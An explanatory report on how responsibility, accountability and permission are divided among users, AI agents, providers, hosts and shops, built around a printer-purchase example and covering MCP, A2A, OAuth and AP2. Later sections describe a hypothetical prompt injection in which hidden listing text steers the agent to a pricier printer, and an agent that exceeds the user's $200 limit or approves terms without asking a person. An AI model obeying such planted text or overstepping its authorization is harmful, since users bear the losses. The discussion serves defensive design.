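# How responsibility is divided among the user, the agent and the host in AI agent workflows

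## Who are the user, the agent and the host?

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out steps towards a task by using tools such as a web browser, a calendar or a payment form. The person who sets the task seldom runs the software. One company supplies it, an application (often another company's) runs it, and much of the work happens on websites that belong to third parties. Delegation means handing over a task together with limited authority to carry it out. People have long delegated to assistants, brokers and contractors. Unlike them, an AI agent has no money and no legal standing, so when its work goes wrong, a person or a company has to bear the loss. Usually several people or companies had some part in the work.

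Suppose a woman asks the agent in a chat application to buy her a printer, for at most $200, from a shop where she has an account. The agent searches the shop's listings, compares a few models, fills in the order form and pays with the card on her account. In a workplace version of this example, her employer has set up the agent for its staff.

| Party | What it does | In the printer purchase |
|---|---|---|
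| User | Gives the agent the task; the agent acts for her | The woman who wants a printer |
| Agent | Chooses and carries out the steps, using tools | The software that searches, compares and orders |
| Agent provider | Supplies the agent and answers for its design | The company that built the shopping agent |
| Host | Runs the agent's session and passes its requests to tools | The chat application, and the company behind it |
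| Outside platform | Offers the service on which the agent acts, but does not run the agent | The shop |
| Deployer | Puts an agent to work for its own staff or customers and sets its limits | The employer, in the workplace version |

The model provider, the company that trained the underlying AI model, may be a separate party or may also be the agent provider.

### Two meanings of "host"

Writers on agents use "host" for two different companies. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI applications to tools and data, defines hosts as the applications that initiate connections. In this protocol, the host also manages those connections, enforces consent requirements, handles the user's authorization decisions and keeps the full conversation. The service at the other end receives only the context it needs. By this definition, the host in the printer purchase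 is the chat application.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), an economic study of who should control the automated use of an account, uses "host platform" to mean the service that holds the account. By that definition, the host is the shop. A rule that "the host must obtain the user's consent" would therefore apply to one company or the other, depending on which definition the reader uses.

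From here on, "host" has the protocol's meaning and the shop is an outside platform. The distinction matters in practice because the agent's requests to tools pass through the application, so its maker can stop an order before it reaches the shop, whereas the shop sees only what arrives. The protocol's documents describe what a host is for, but the company that built a particular chat application decides how much the application asks its user before placing an order.

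### One company, several roles

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a product for which OpenAI supplied the model, the agent, the remote browser the agent worked in, a terminal for running code, and connectors to outside services such as Google Drive. If the user had bought her printer through this product, OpenAI would have been the model provider, agent provider and host. She would have had the convenience of complaining to only one company, but that company would also have designed and run the agent and held much of the evidence about what it did.

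Other agents divide the work differently. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) deals with agents that call a model over a vendor's interface, which it describes as the default way to deploy a capable agent. An operator controls the prompts, tools and surrounding infrastructure, while the vendor runs the model and logs each call against an account. The vendor may be able to trace the operator even though the vendor did not choose the tools or write the instructions. A company's role therefore depends less on its name than on which of the jobs in the table it was doing when the order went out.

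The agent has its own row in that table, but it is an unusual party. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) treats it as a tool, like a browser the user has chosen, so its activity is not a separate claim by a third party. Zhang and Xu similarly argue that the agent's authority derives from the account holder's, and that she remains the party to the contract with the platform. Both works are about access to websites, not blame, and the tool view holds only as long as the agent stays within what the user authorized. If the agent orders a $260 printer, it has exceeded that authorization, and calling it her tool doesn't settle who should bear the extra $60.

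### Responsibility, accountability, liability and oversight

People use these four words almost interchangeably, and the $260 printer pulls them apart.

Responsibility for a task is the simplest kind, and it means having the job of doing it. The user had the job of stating her limit, and she did. The agent had the job of finding and ordering a printer within that limit, and the agent provider had the job of building an agent that keeps to a stated limit. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), defines delegation as transferring authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. This describes delegation to a human assistant fairly well. Software can be given the authority to act, but it can't take on the responsibility or accountability. The paper also warns that responsibility can become so diffuse that nobody can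 tell who is culpable.

The most useful definition of accountability comes from public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about the institutions of the European Union, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the example, the agent provider has to explain to a consumer authority why its agent ignored a $200 limit, and risks a fine if the authority rejects the explanation.

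Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. A provider that publishes its agent's logs is transparent but may not be accountable to anyone. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens later distinguished this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise an official or an organisation. The mechanism is the relevant sense here, because one can check whether a forum exists and whether it can impose consequences on the actor.

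Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. For example, a court might order the agent provider to repay the $60. A party can be liable without being accountable in Bovens's sense, because it can pay without explaining its actions, as when a company settles a claim without admitting fault.

Oversight is the ability to understand what an agent is doing and to correct or stop it in time. The chat application shows the user a total of $260, and she can cancel before the order goes out. Bovens similarly distinguishes control, which can work in advance through orders and incentives, from accountability, which concerns what has already happened. One party can have control while another is accountable. The shop could have held the order, but it doesn't have to explain to the user why the agent overspent. The agent provider does, even though it may have had nobody monitoring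 the agent.

### The requester, the worker and the site

People delegated small online tasks through an intermediary long before agents could do them. Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005, and Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026) confirm that it closed on September 30, 2026. TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* puts the workforce at more than 500,000 at its peak. "Requesters" posted tasks such as tagging photos or transcribing speech, workers did them, typically for a few cents each, and Amazon ran the site. The requester's role corresponds to the user's, the worker's to the agent's, and Amazon's roughly to the host's.

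At the end, the requester decided whether to accept the work. Under Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, she could reject it for good cause, which cancelled the payment. Amazon called its site a "venue" and disclaimed any responsibility for resolving disputes. If she did nothing, the system approved the work automatically after a delay she had set, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Approving and rejecting work*. Under a similar rule, the now-closed site will approve any of its last tasks that requesters have not dealt with by October 30.

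*Taking A HIT* (2016) lists lost pay, time and reputation among the effects of having work rejected, and notes that Amazon's stance left workers little recourse. In an experiment that asked workers about the agreement, 437 of the 1,092 comments collected dealt with the risk of rejected work. Some workers depended on the site for their living. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) recalls turning to it in 2015, when an illness forced her to work from home, and relying on it as a full-time job.

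Sometimes software judged the work. *Operating an Employer Reputation System* (Silberman and Irani, 2016) describes software that compared workers' answers to the same task and posted the task again if they differed. It then paid the workers in the majority but not the one who disagreed, on the assumption that she was wrong. By Bovens's test, that worker faced consequences and had no chance to explain.

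An AI agent fails the same test. If asked why it bought a $260 printer, it will give a fluent reason, but *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, warns that such justifications are likely to be confabulated. The agent also can't suffer consequences, because it has no wages to lose, and if the user deletes it, it is the provider that loses a customer.

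This changes who bears the loss. When a requester rejected a badly tagged photo, she kept her few cents and the worker went unpaid. The user who rejects the printer has already paid the shop and has no wage to withhold from the agent, so she bears the loss unless a company covers it.

An AI agent's mistakes can also take effect sooner than a crowdworker's. Crowdworkers returned their results for inspection, and the agreement forbade them to represent themselves as the requester's agent. The AI agent places the order from the user's account, so a mistake takes effect at the shop before the user has inspected anything, unless someone has built in an earlier stop.

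Amazon could call itself a venue because there was a separate person on each side of it. That description fits poorly when the host also supplies the agent, because there is then no independent worker.

It might be possible to recreate a worker's incentives in software. Tomašev and colleagues imagine markets in which agents have reputations, and an agent that defaults on a task may have to cover the price difference when the task is auctioned again. The agent's owner would still pay, so the scheme would discipline the company behind the software. This might work well, provided the market can identify the owner.

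### OpenAI's division of roles, and what came after

The white paper by Shavit and colleagues is also an early attempt from within the industry to define each party's role. It names three primary parties. The model developer trains the AI model and so broadly sets what the whole system can do. The system deployer builds and operates the larger system, which includes writing the standing instructions, routing the model's calls to tools and giving users an interface. The user starts the agent and sets its goal.

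These terms only partly match those in the table above. OpenAI's "system deployer" covers both the host and much of what the agent provider does, while an employer who only sets limits for its staff does not clearly fit any of the terms. Companies can also share a role. In the paper's example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI is the model developer, and it shares the deployer's role with the firm that builds the app, because OpenAI serves the model and its tools while the firm chooses the instructions and the interface. Shavit and colleagues set aside the question of how the two should split the deployer's duties.

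Their next example resembles the printer one. A user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, but it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, and the deployer could have required approval for the purchase. The user could have chosen not to delegate purchases to a system with known faults, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Each party can blame another, and in the worst case the blame falls on one that could not reasonably have prevented the harm.

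Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one "human entity" (a person, company or other legal entity) should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, so that somebody has a reason to take precautions. They expect the division of responsibility to vary with context, and do not offer their three roles as a scheme for allocating it. If a hospital uses a diagnostic agent, for example, more of the responsibility might fall on the doctor who uses it, whereas more might fall on the developer of a consumer app that contains the same kind of agent.

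The four precautions in the plane-ticket case are hardly equal burdens, though. The deployer has to add an approval prompt, which creates a little friction on each purchase, while the user has to give up the service altogether. A company that sells agents has some interest in a list that presents the two together.

Bovens calls this difficulty the problem of many hands, and describes four ways a forum can deal with it inside a large organisation. It can hold the organisation liable as a whole, hold the person at the top or any member responsible, or judge each person by his own contribution. The companies involved in a printer order are not one organisation and have no common superior, and it would be hard to justify holding the shop responsible for the agent's error merely because the shop took part. That leaves judging each company by its own contribution. Bovens considers this the most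 morally adequate approach, but it also requires the most evidence.

Later works add more parties to OpenAI's list. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026) lists the delegating user or organisation, the agent provider, the model provider, the tool or plug-in provider, the orchestrating platform and the deploying organisation. It notes that a contract between the user and the agent provider does not settle the boundaries of responsibility among the others. For example, the extra $60 might trace back to a price-comparison plug-in from a firm she has never heard of. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) separates an agent's owner from the "triggering user" whose request sets off the harmful action. It concludes that responsibility cannot be clearly attributed or enforced under current designs, partly because agents lack verifiable identity and reliable authentication.

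*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) is more hopeful and proposes to compute each party's share of responsibility from a record of the agent's steps. In a worked example on WebArena, a test of agents on web tasks, one recorded state points to the platform operator's failure to enforce limits on navigation. The end user's share stays negligible unless she had authorized the action beforehand or someone had disclosed the risk. To compute precise shares, however, someone must first decide how much weight to give each kind of failing, which depends on a judgement about what each party was obliged to do. A complete log of the printer order would show that the chat application passed on a purchase of $260, but people would still have to decide whether the application's maker had a duty to check the total against her $200.

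## How does a task pass from the user to the agent and back?

The chat application had both the $260 total and the $200 limit, and whether its maker should have checked one against the other depends partly on that fact. The Model Context Protocol messages for the printer order show what information each party had, and when.

In this example, the shop runs a tool server, a program that offers the shop's functions (searching, filling a basket, placing an order) to AI applications in the protocol's format. Without one, the agent would have to use the shop's ordinary web pages through a browser.

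The current version of the protocol dates from July 28, 2026. In earlier versions, the application and the server began with a handshake and then shared a session. The new version drops both, according to the project's release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Every request now includes the protocol version, the name of the calling application and a list of what that application can do, so any copy of the server can answer it without a record of earlier requests. Developers had asked for the change to make their servers more reliable and easier to scale. Anthropic was still rolling out support across its Claude products when it published *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

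### From the chat window to the shop

The user types her request, and the host asks the shop's server which tools it offers. The server returns a list of each tool's name, description and expected inputs. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers these exchanges, allows the list to vary with the authorization sent with the host's request. The shop could leave its ordering tool off the list for an application that may only browse. So far the shop knows which application is calling, but it hasn't seen the user's message or her limit.

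The host then gives the model the conversation and the list of tools, and the model picks a tool and fills in its inputs, for example an order for a particular printer. This is only a proposal, because the model can't contact the shop and the host has to send the request. The host now has both the user's original words and the proposed order. If another company runs the model, that company's servers have also processed both. The user sees the proposal only if the application displays it.

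Once the host sends the call, the server acts on it. Without a session, the server needs another way to link a call to earlier ones. In the specification's shopping example, the server creates a basket, returns an identifier for it, and expects the model to include that identifier in every later call. If the model confuses two baskets, the shop will fill the wrong one, and its records will look normal. The server should also check on each call that the caller is allowed to use the basket, since having the identifier doesn't prove permission.

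The host receives the result and passes it to the model, which writes the user a summary. She may read only "Your printer is on its way," even if the shop's reply included the price.

Errors return by the same route. If the model might be able to fix the problem, the specification recommends that the host show it the error so it can adjust its inputs and try again. Suppose the shop replies that the $190 printer is out of stock, and the model orders the next best one for $260. Every message in that exchange is valid. The user may have approved the first order, but whether her approval covers the second depends on how the host's maker wrote the consent rules.

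### Who has to ask the user?

According to the Model Context Protocol's overview, the host must obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, and users should understand what a tool does before they authorize it. The overview adds that the protocol itself cannot enforce these principles.

The duty is also weaker than it looks, because the overview's "must" about consent is in lower case. The specification follows an internet convention under which words such as MUST and SHOULD have their formal force only in capitals. The detailed rules on tools are in capitals but use SHOULD, which a developer may depart from with good reason. Under these rules, there SHOULD always be a human who can deny a call, and the application SHOULD ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, show the user the inputs before sending them and log the use of tools for audit. Servers, by contrast, MUST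 validate inputs, control access and limit how often a caller can use a tool.

A chat application that places orders without asking the user could therefore still claim to follow the protocol. One practical argument for this leniency is that searching the shop's listings is also a tool call, and few people would tolerate a prompt before every search. But the specification could have required confirmation only for purchases.

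The protocol does not enforce consent because it governs messages between programs, while the user gives consent on a screen inside the host. Every request must include the protocol version, the application's identity and its capabilities, but none of these required fields records whether a person approved the call. The shop may therefore be unable to tell an order the user reviewed from one she never saw.

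The host therefore had the best information for catching the extra $60. This doesn't settle what its maker owed the user, but it makes "we couldn't have known" a poor defence. That defence would be stronger if she had asked for "something reasonably priced", because software can compare $260 with $200 far more reliably than it can judge what she considers reasonable.

In the workplace version, the employer may also be able to stop the order. The July release puts the tool's name in the outer header of each request, so a company's network gateway can read it without opening the message and could block every call to an ordering tool. A server's developer can also choose to copy individual inputs into the header. A price in whole cents would qualify, so the gateway could in principle stop orders above a set amount, provided the shop included the price in the header.

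### When the shop has a question

Sometimes the server needs information only the user can supply, such as whether she wants the printer delivered or will collect it. The protocol calls a request for such information elicitation. Servers used to be able to send these requests over an open connection, but under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* they can send them only in reply to a call. The server answers the order with a result marked "input required" that includes its question. The host puts the question to the user, then sends the original order again with her answer. Since the server may not keep a record of the first call, it can also attach data it will need later, which the host returns without reading. If that data affects permission or the order itself, the server has to protect it against tampering, because it passes through someone else's software.

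The user can accept, decline, or cancel by closing the window, which the protocol treats as making no choice. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires the host to show which server is asking, to offer clear ways to decline or cancel, and to let her review and change her answers before they are sent. These requirements are marked MUST, so the protocol, oddly, protects her more firmly when the shop asks for her delivery preference than when her agent spends her money.

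The server must not ask for payment details in a form that the host displays. Instead it sends a link, and the host shows her the web domain and asks whether she wants to open the link. She then types her card number on the shop's own page, so the number never passes through the host or the model. Her "accept" means only that she agreed to open the page, and the host has to send the order again to find out whether she finished. The host's log of this step is therefore evidence that she visited the payment page, but only weak evidence that she agreed to pay.

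A server can use the same mechanism as a check on the agent. In the release post, the head of product at Supabase, a database company, describes plans for its tools to confirm the cost of a new project with the user before creating it. The shop could ask the user, "This printer costs $260. Continue?"

Two things limit how much this would help the shop. A host can declare that it doesn't support such questions, and then the server isn't allowed to send them. When the host does display the form, the answer comes back from the host, so the shop has to trust that a person gave it. A confirmation page on the shop's own site gives better evidence that a person answered, but it takes the customer away from the application she chose to use.

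### Handing the work to another agent

Ordering one printer takes a few calls. If the employer wanted forty printers for a new office, its agent might pass the job to a supplier's agent, and the work might take days. The Model Context Protocol has an optional extension for long-running operations that lets the application check on progress. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, is for work that one agent delegates to another. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the text of version 1.0 became final on March 12, 2026, and the project moved on August 17 to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also houses the Model Context Protocol.

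Each A2A agent publishes a card at a fixed web address. The card describes what the agent can do, how to reach it and how to authenticate. The employer's agent reads the supplier's card and sends the supplier's agent a message. The supplier's agent can answer a simple request directly, or it can open a task, which has its own identifier and moves through a series of states.

| Task state | In the order for forty printers |
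|---|---|
| Submitted | The supplier's agent has acknowledged the job |
| Working | It is finding stock and prices |
| Input required | It has paused because it needs an answer, such as which colour |
| Authorization required | It has paused until the caller supplies a needed authorization |
| Completed | It has finished and returned the result |
| Failed | It has stopped because of an error |
| Canceled | The task was called off before it finished |
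| Rejected | It has decided not to take the job |

A ninth state, "unspecified", is a technical placeholder. The caller can't cancel a task once it has completed, so if the supplier's agent has bought the wrong printers, the remedy is a return or a refund.

Google Cloud's *REST Resource* describes "input required" as a pause for additional user input. But the supplier's question goes to the employer's agent, and it reaches a person only if the employer's software passes it on. In Ghumare's sample code, the calling program labels its own message as coming from the "user". If the supplier's agent asks whether $260 per printer is acceptable and the employer's agent says yes without asking anyone, the supplier's record may show that a user agreed when no person did.

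The employer also can't see the model, memory, tools or plan of the supplier's agent, because A2A treats remote agents as opaque. By default the call doesn't return until the task has ended or paused, although the caller can arrange for updates along the way. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, compare several ways to divide such work. A single agent that picks all its own tools needs a highly capable model, and access to many tools makes it more likely to invent one that doesn't exist. If agents from the software providers choose the tools instead, the user's agent can be simpler, but the providers may bundle their services to share as little information as possible. In either design the user has only a partial or indirect view of what each agent does. This shifts responsibility towards the supplier,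 since the employer can set terms and inspect the result but can't supervise the steps.

### Pull requests and hired workers

The handover is less risky in programming. A developer assigns a written issue, such as a bug report, to a coding agent such as GitHub's Copilot coding agent. The agent works on a separate branch of the code, runs the tests and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge its changes into the main version. A reviewer can see every changed line before merging, so a mistake normally stays in the branch until somebody merges it. The printer order has no equivalent of the branch, except perhaps the basket.

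In a marketplace for AI workers, a requester posts a job, an agent returns the work, and the requester accepts or rejects it. This resembles Mechanical Turk, with the agent's owner collecting the fee. The A2A task states don't fit this arrangement well. In A2A, according to Google Cloud's definitions, "rejected" means that the agent has declined the job, whereas on Mechanical Turk the requester rejected finished work. The agent also reports when a task is "completed", and A2A has no state for the requester's acceptance. If a marketplace released payment on completion, the seller would decide whether it had delivered, so the marketplace needs a separate acceptance step and a rule for disputes.

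The acceptance step is more useful for some tasks than for others. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish tasks by how easy the result is to verify and how much success depends on taste. A requester can test code, but she decides for herself whether a logo is compelling, and the agent's owner would have little basis for disputing a rejection.

### Whose instructions prevail?

All of these handovers require the agent to determine whose instructions to follow. In the workplace version, it receives instructions from at least three sources, and the companies that train the models publish rules for ranking those sources.

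The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root rules from OpenAI, which nobody else can override, come first, followed by system-level rules, the developer's instructions and then the user's. Guidelines come last and are defaults that any of these parties can change. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, names Anthropic, operators and users as the parties whose instructions count. It gives them trust roughly in that order, though not as a strict hierarchy. "Developer" and "operator" both mean whoever builds on the model and writes its standing instructions. In the example, that is the employer or the firm that sold it the agent.

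Suppose the employer's standing instructions require a manager's approval for any purchase over $150. The user asks the agent to buy a printer for up to $200 and tells it not to bother the manager. The agent finds one for $190, and the shop's listing contains hidden instructions for AI agents to choose the $260 model instead.

Under both documents, the agent should hold the order and tell the user that it needs the manager's approval. The employer's rule takes priority over the user's instruction and has an obvious business purpose. The agent also shouldn't follow the shop's hidden text, because both companies want their models to treat instructions found in web pages and tool results as information.

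Deciding by rank alone would give the wrong answer if the employer earned a commission from one supplier and instructed the agent to tell staff that no cheaper printer exists. Anthropic's constitution lets operators restrict what Claude does for users, but it doesn't let them turn Claude against users' basic interests or have it deceive users in ways that damage those interests. Claude could decline to discuss other suppliers, but it should not lie about them.

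If these rankings put the employer's instruction above the user's, it would also be unfair to blame her for what the agent did under it. But the documents describe how each company wants its model to behave, and training doesn't fully achieve this, so an approval rule that exists only as a sentence in the model's instructions is much weaker than one that the host's code enforces before sending the order. An employer that buys an agent from another firm should also check where its $150 rule ends up. If the product adds the rule to the conversation as ordinary user text, the model may give it no more weight than the user's request to ignore it.

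### Does responsibility travel with the task?

Tomašev and colleagues count a handover of subtasks as delegation only if it also transfers authority and responsibility, which they think most current systems don't do.

The printer purchase supports at least their criticism. The subtasks pass without trouble because searching, filling the basket and ordering each have a tool with defined inputs. Authority passes only in part. The credentials sent with a request can establish whose account the agent is using, but the $200 limit remains in the conversation unless someone puts it into a form that can be sent with the order. None of these messages transfers responsibility. The closest thing is a field on the A2A card that can name the organisation behind an agent. The user can then see whom to complain to, but not what that organisation has agreed to answer for.

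Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. The shop's server has a wide zone of indifference and no reason to question a valid order for a $260 printer. In a longer chain, each agent may pass on a slightly wrong instruction because it breaks no rule. They propose building agents that stop and challenge a request, or ask a human to verify it, when it is technically permitted but ambiguous in context.

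This seems poorly suited to enforcing a $200 limit, because it relies on the judgement of the same model that just overspent, when a one-line comparison in the host would be enough. It would be more useful for the user who asked for a decent printer at a reasonable price, because there is no number to compare and somebody has to notice that $260 might surprise her. Their other suggestion, stricter limits on actions that are hard to undo, suits both cases. The agent could fill baskets freely and face a check only when it places the order.

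A user can't transfer responsibility to software, for the reasons given earlier, so every order she places through an agent fails this part of the test, however well the engineers design the messages. Companies, however, can transfer responsibility to each other. For example, when the employer's agent passes the order for forty printers to the supplier's agent, the supplier can agree to cover the cost if its agent exceeds the price limit. Neither protocol's standard messages show whether the supplier has agreed, so the employer would have to check the contract.

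## How does the user's permission travel with the agent?

Whether the user's $200 limit reaches the shop and the bank depends on what the agent presents when it acts in her name.

The agent can use a shop's website in a browser where the user has already logged in. It can hold an access token, a piece of data that lets software do certain things in the user's account. Or it can present a mandate, a signed statement of what the user authorized.

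| What the agent uses | What the shop can tell | Where her $200 limit is |
|---|---|---|
| Her logged-in session | Someone is using her account, and the agent's clicks may look like hers | In the conversation |
| An access token | Which account and which application, and which agent if the token identifies it | Usually still in the conversation |
| A signed mandate | An agent with a particular key is acting on terms that she, or the agent provider, signed | In the mandate |

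A logged-in session is the easiest to set up, but it lets the agent do almost anything she could do herself, such as change her delivery address. The agent could identify itself in the label that browsers send to websites, but any program can put anything in that label. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) considers the label insufficient for this reason. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose browser agent shops in customers' accounts, is partly about whether an agent has to identify itself.

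South and colleagues give the example of a physician's agent that signs in to a telemedicine portal with an ordinary login. The portal therefore treats the agent as able to do whatever a physician can, and opens every record, including a video assessment. The agent can read only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the text and adds a standard caveat that it did not use all the information. The physician overlooks the caveat. If the login had identified the agent as text-only, the portal could have sent the video to a person for review.

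### How an access token works

Many websites already offer something better than a shared login. OAuth 2.0 is a standard that lets, for example, a calendar service read a customer's itinerary from an airline without knowing her airline password. In the printer purchase it would work like this:

1. The chat application sends the user to the shop's login page with a list of the permissions it wants, such as searching the listings and placing orders.
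2. She logs in there and approves the list. The application never sees her password.
3. The shop sends back a one-time code, which the application exchanges for an access token.
4. The application attaches the token to each request, and the shop checks it before acting.

The token's scope lists what it allows, so the shop will refuse an order if the token covers only searching. Its audience is the service it is meant for, so the user's email provider should reject a token issued for the shop. An expiry time limits how long a stolen or forgotten token works. The user can revoke the token early, although a service that checks tokens without contacting the issuer may accept a revoked one until it expires. Revoking it won't cancel an order the shop has already shipped.

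A scope is usually a short label such as "place orders", with no spending limit, so this token would let the agent buy the $260 printer. Scopes can also be too broad in other ways. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report on a banking conference, notes that a shopping task could give software access to more of a bank account than the purchase requires.

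An ordinary token identifies the user's account and the application calling the shop. An OAuth extension for exchanging tokens adds an "actor" field, so a token can list the user as its subject and the agent as the party acting for her. The shop could then let her place orders of any size herself but hold her agent to a lower limit. Without that field, an order placed by the agent might appear in the shop's records as if she had placed it herself.

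### The confused deputy

Even a genuine, current and correctly scoped token can serve someone else's purpose. Programmers call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. In his example, a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) had permission to write to a folder that also held the billing records. A customer told it to save some output under the billing file's name, and it overwrote the records. The customer wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, and it had no way to track whose permission it was using.

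AI agents are especially prone to this because they read instructions and data as the same kind of text. Suppose hidden text in a listing causes the agent to choose the $260 printer. The order then comes from the right account with a valid token and passes every check the shop makes. Stronger proof of the agent's identity wouldn't help, because it really is the user's agent.

Making the permission small enough that its misuse is tolerable does help, as does having something other than the agent enforce it. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which describes a payment system covered below, takes this approach. It assumes that nobody can currently prevent such attacks reliably and requires developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker.

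### A proposal for authenticated delegation

South and colleagues want an outside service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person gave it the necessary permission. Their design extends OpenID Connect, an addition to OAuth that lets companies such as Google confirm a user's identity to other websites.

The user first registers her agent with the identity provider. The agent then carries information from three tokens. The first identifies her, as in an ordinary login. The second describes the agent and may include what it can and cannot do. The third, which is new, is a delegation token that she signs. It refers to the other two, sets out the agent's limits and expiry, and may include an address where the shop can check whether she has revoked it.

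Somebody still has to turn "buy me a printer for at most $200" into rules a machine can check. South and colleagues would have an AI model draft the rules for the user to review. They would rely mainly on resource limits, such as which files or accounts the agent can use, because ordinary software can enforce these even after an attacker has tricked the model. For purchases, they recommend services that store the card securely and enforce a spending limit, instead of giving the agent the card number and asking it to keep to a budget.

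South and colleagues acknowledge that the user may have to sign in separately for each service, and that the identity provider could track where her agent goes. They also acknowledge that the model may translate her instructions wrongly and she may miss the error. They leave testing this translation step to future work.

The design also relies on outside services to enforce some of the limits, so a shop that received a $200 limit with the order and still charged $260 could hardly defend itself by saying that it had only seen a valid order.

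### Signed mandates for payments

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, applies a similar idea to purchases. The first version covered purchases made with the user present, according to AP2's early roadmap. The current documented version, 0.2, also covers purchases made when she is absent. The standards work continues at the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys.

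AP2 splits her permission into two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what she is buying and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers the amount and the card, and goes to the company that holds her payment details (the "credential provider"), the card network and the shop's payment processor. Because of this split, a shop that doesn't process its own payments need not learn her maximum, which it might otherwise use as a target price.

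If the user is present, the agent fills the basket and the shop signs its contents and price. A "trusted surface" then shows her the purchase. This can be a wallet app or a fixed part of the chat application, but it must be ordinary software that doesn't use an AI model. She approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates. Each contains a hash of the signed basket, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the order.

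If the user will be absent, she approves conditions in advance, such as a particular shop, a list of acceptable printers and a $200 limit. AP2 calls the result an open mandate. It contains the agent's public key, so another program can't use it. When the agent finds a suitable printer, it signs a closed mandate for that particular basket and submits both mandates. The shop checks the items, and the credential provider checks the amount before it releases the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to make these checks, even at a company that uses AI elsewhere.

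A mandate described as "signed by the user" may carry the agent provider's signature instead, because AP2 also allows the provider to sign with its own key after obtaining the user's consent. The sample open mandates in the documentation use a key labelled "agent-provider-key-1". The mandate is then the provider's statement that the user agreed. The provider must prevent the agent from accessing the key. Even so, if the user later disputes the purchase, the main evidence against her would come from a company that might otherwise have to pay. A credential from her bank would be more convincing evidence.

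Visa and Mastercard are building their own versions. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants, according to *Provable Authority* (2026), a paper that proposes a rival scheme. Authenticating an agent is different from showing what the user allowed it to buy. Mastercard's framework, Verifiable Intent, is closer to AP2. FIDO groups are developing common standards from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, with Mastercard and Visa chairing the payments group, according to agentpaymentsprotocol.eu (2026), an unsigned website that covers AP2.

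American Express published its own framework on October 13, 2026. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), the customer approves instructions such as the merchant and the maximum budget, and the agent receives a payment credential instead of her card number. The framework had no live integrations at the time.

### A $189 printer with $14 shipping

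Suppose the user approves a $200 limit and goes to lunch. The agent finds a printer for $189. The payment passes if shipping is free, but $14 shipping brings it to $203, so it fails if the limit covers the total.

In AP2, the limit applies to the total amount of the transaction, so the credential provider must refuse the $203 payment. The protocol lets the provider bring the user back to approve that amount herself. The limit would also have stopped the purchase of the $260 printer, which the agent ordered when its first choice was out of stock.

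But if she meant $200 for the printer alone, the refusal is a mistake. AP2's standard conditions can't express that limit, because its item conditions cover products and quantities but not prices. A developer could define a new condition, but a company whose software didn't recognize it would have to treat it as failed. Having the approval screen read "up to $200, including shipping and tax" would be simpler.

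The spending limit can also be set or read in the wrong unit. AP2 defines it in cents, and its full sample writes $200 as 20000, but the short example beside the definition gives a maximum of "100.50", as if the unit were dollars. A developer who followed that example and wrote 200 for $200 would set a limit of $2. That mistake is harmless because the purchase fails, but software that read 20000 as dollars would allow a $20,000 printer.

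The agent also drafts the mandate. If it writes $2,000 by mistake and she approves it without reading closely, every later check will enforce the wrong limit.

### Passing permission to a second agent

Suppose the employer in the workplace version wants forty printers at no more than $200 each, or $8,000 in all. Its agent passes the job to a purchasing agent run by another firm. The second agent needs to order printers, but it doesn't need to see the staff's past orders or buy furniture. The purchasing agent's permission should therefore be narrower than the first agent's, and it shouldn't be able to give a third agent broader permission than it received.

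South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent reply with a structured statement of how it interprets the limits. In their example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies that it takes this to mean read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and either the user or the project-management agent approves that interpretation. If the project-management agent approves it, no person has checked that the two agents understood the limits correctly.

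*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes cryptographic credentials that an agent can restrict further before passing them on but cannot widen. A model may still choose the restrictions, so the purchasing agent may receive broader permission than the job needs.

Narrowing permissions is also not enough to stop an agent from promising the same money twice. If the employer's agent gives two suppliers permission to spend $8,000 each, neither permission exceeds the original, but together the suppliers could spend $16,000. *Provable Authority* proposes reserving each amount against a shared total before issuing a single-use credential. This requires someone to keep a central record, which seems hard to avoid when several agents spend from one budget.

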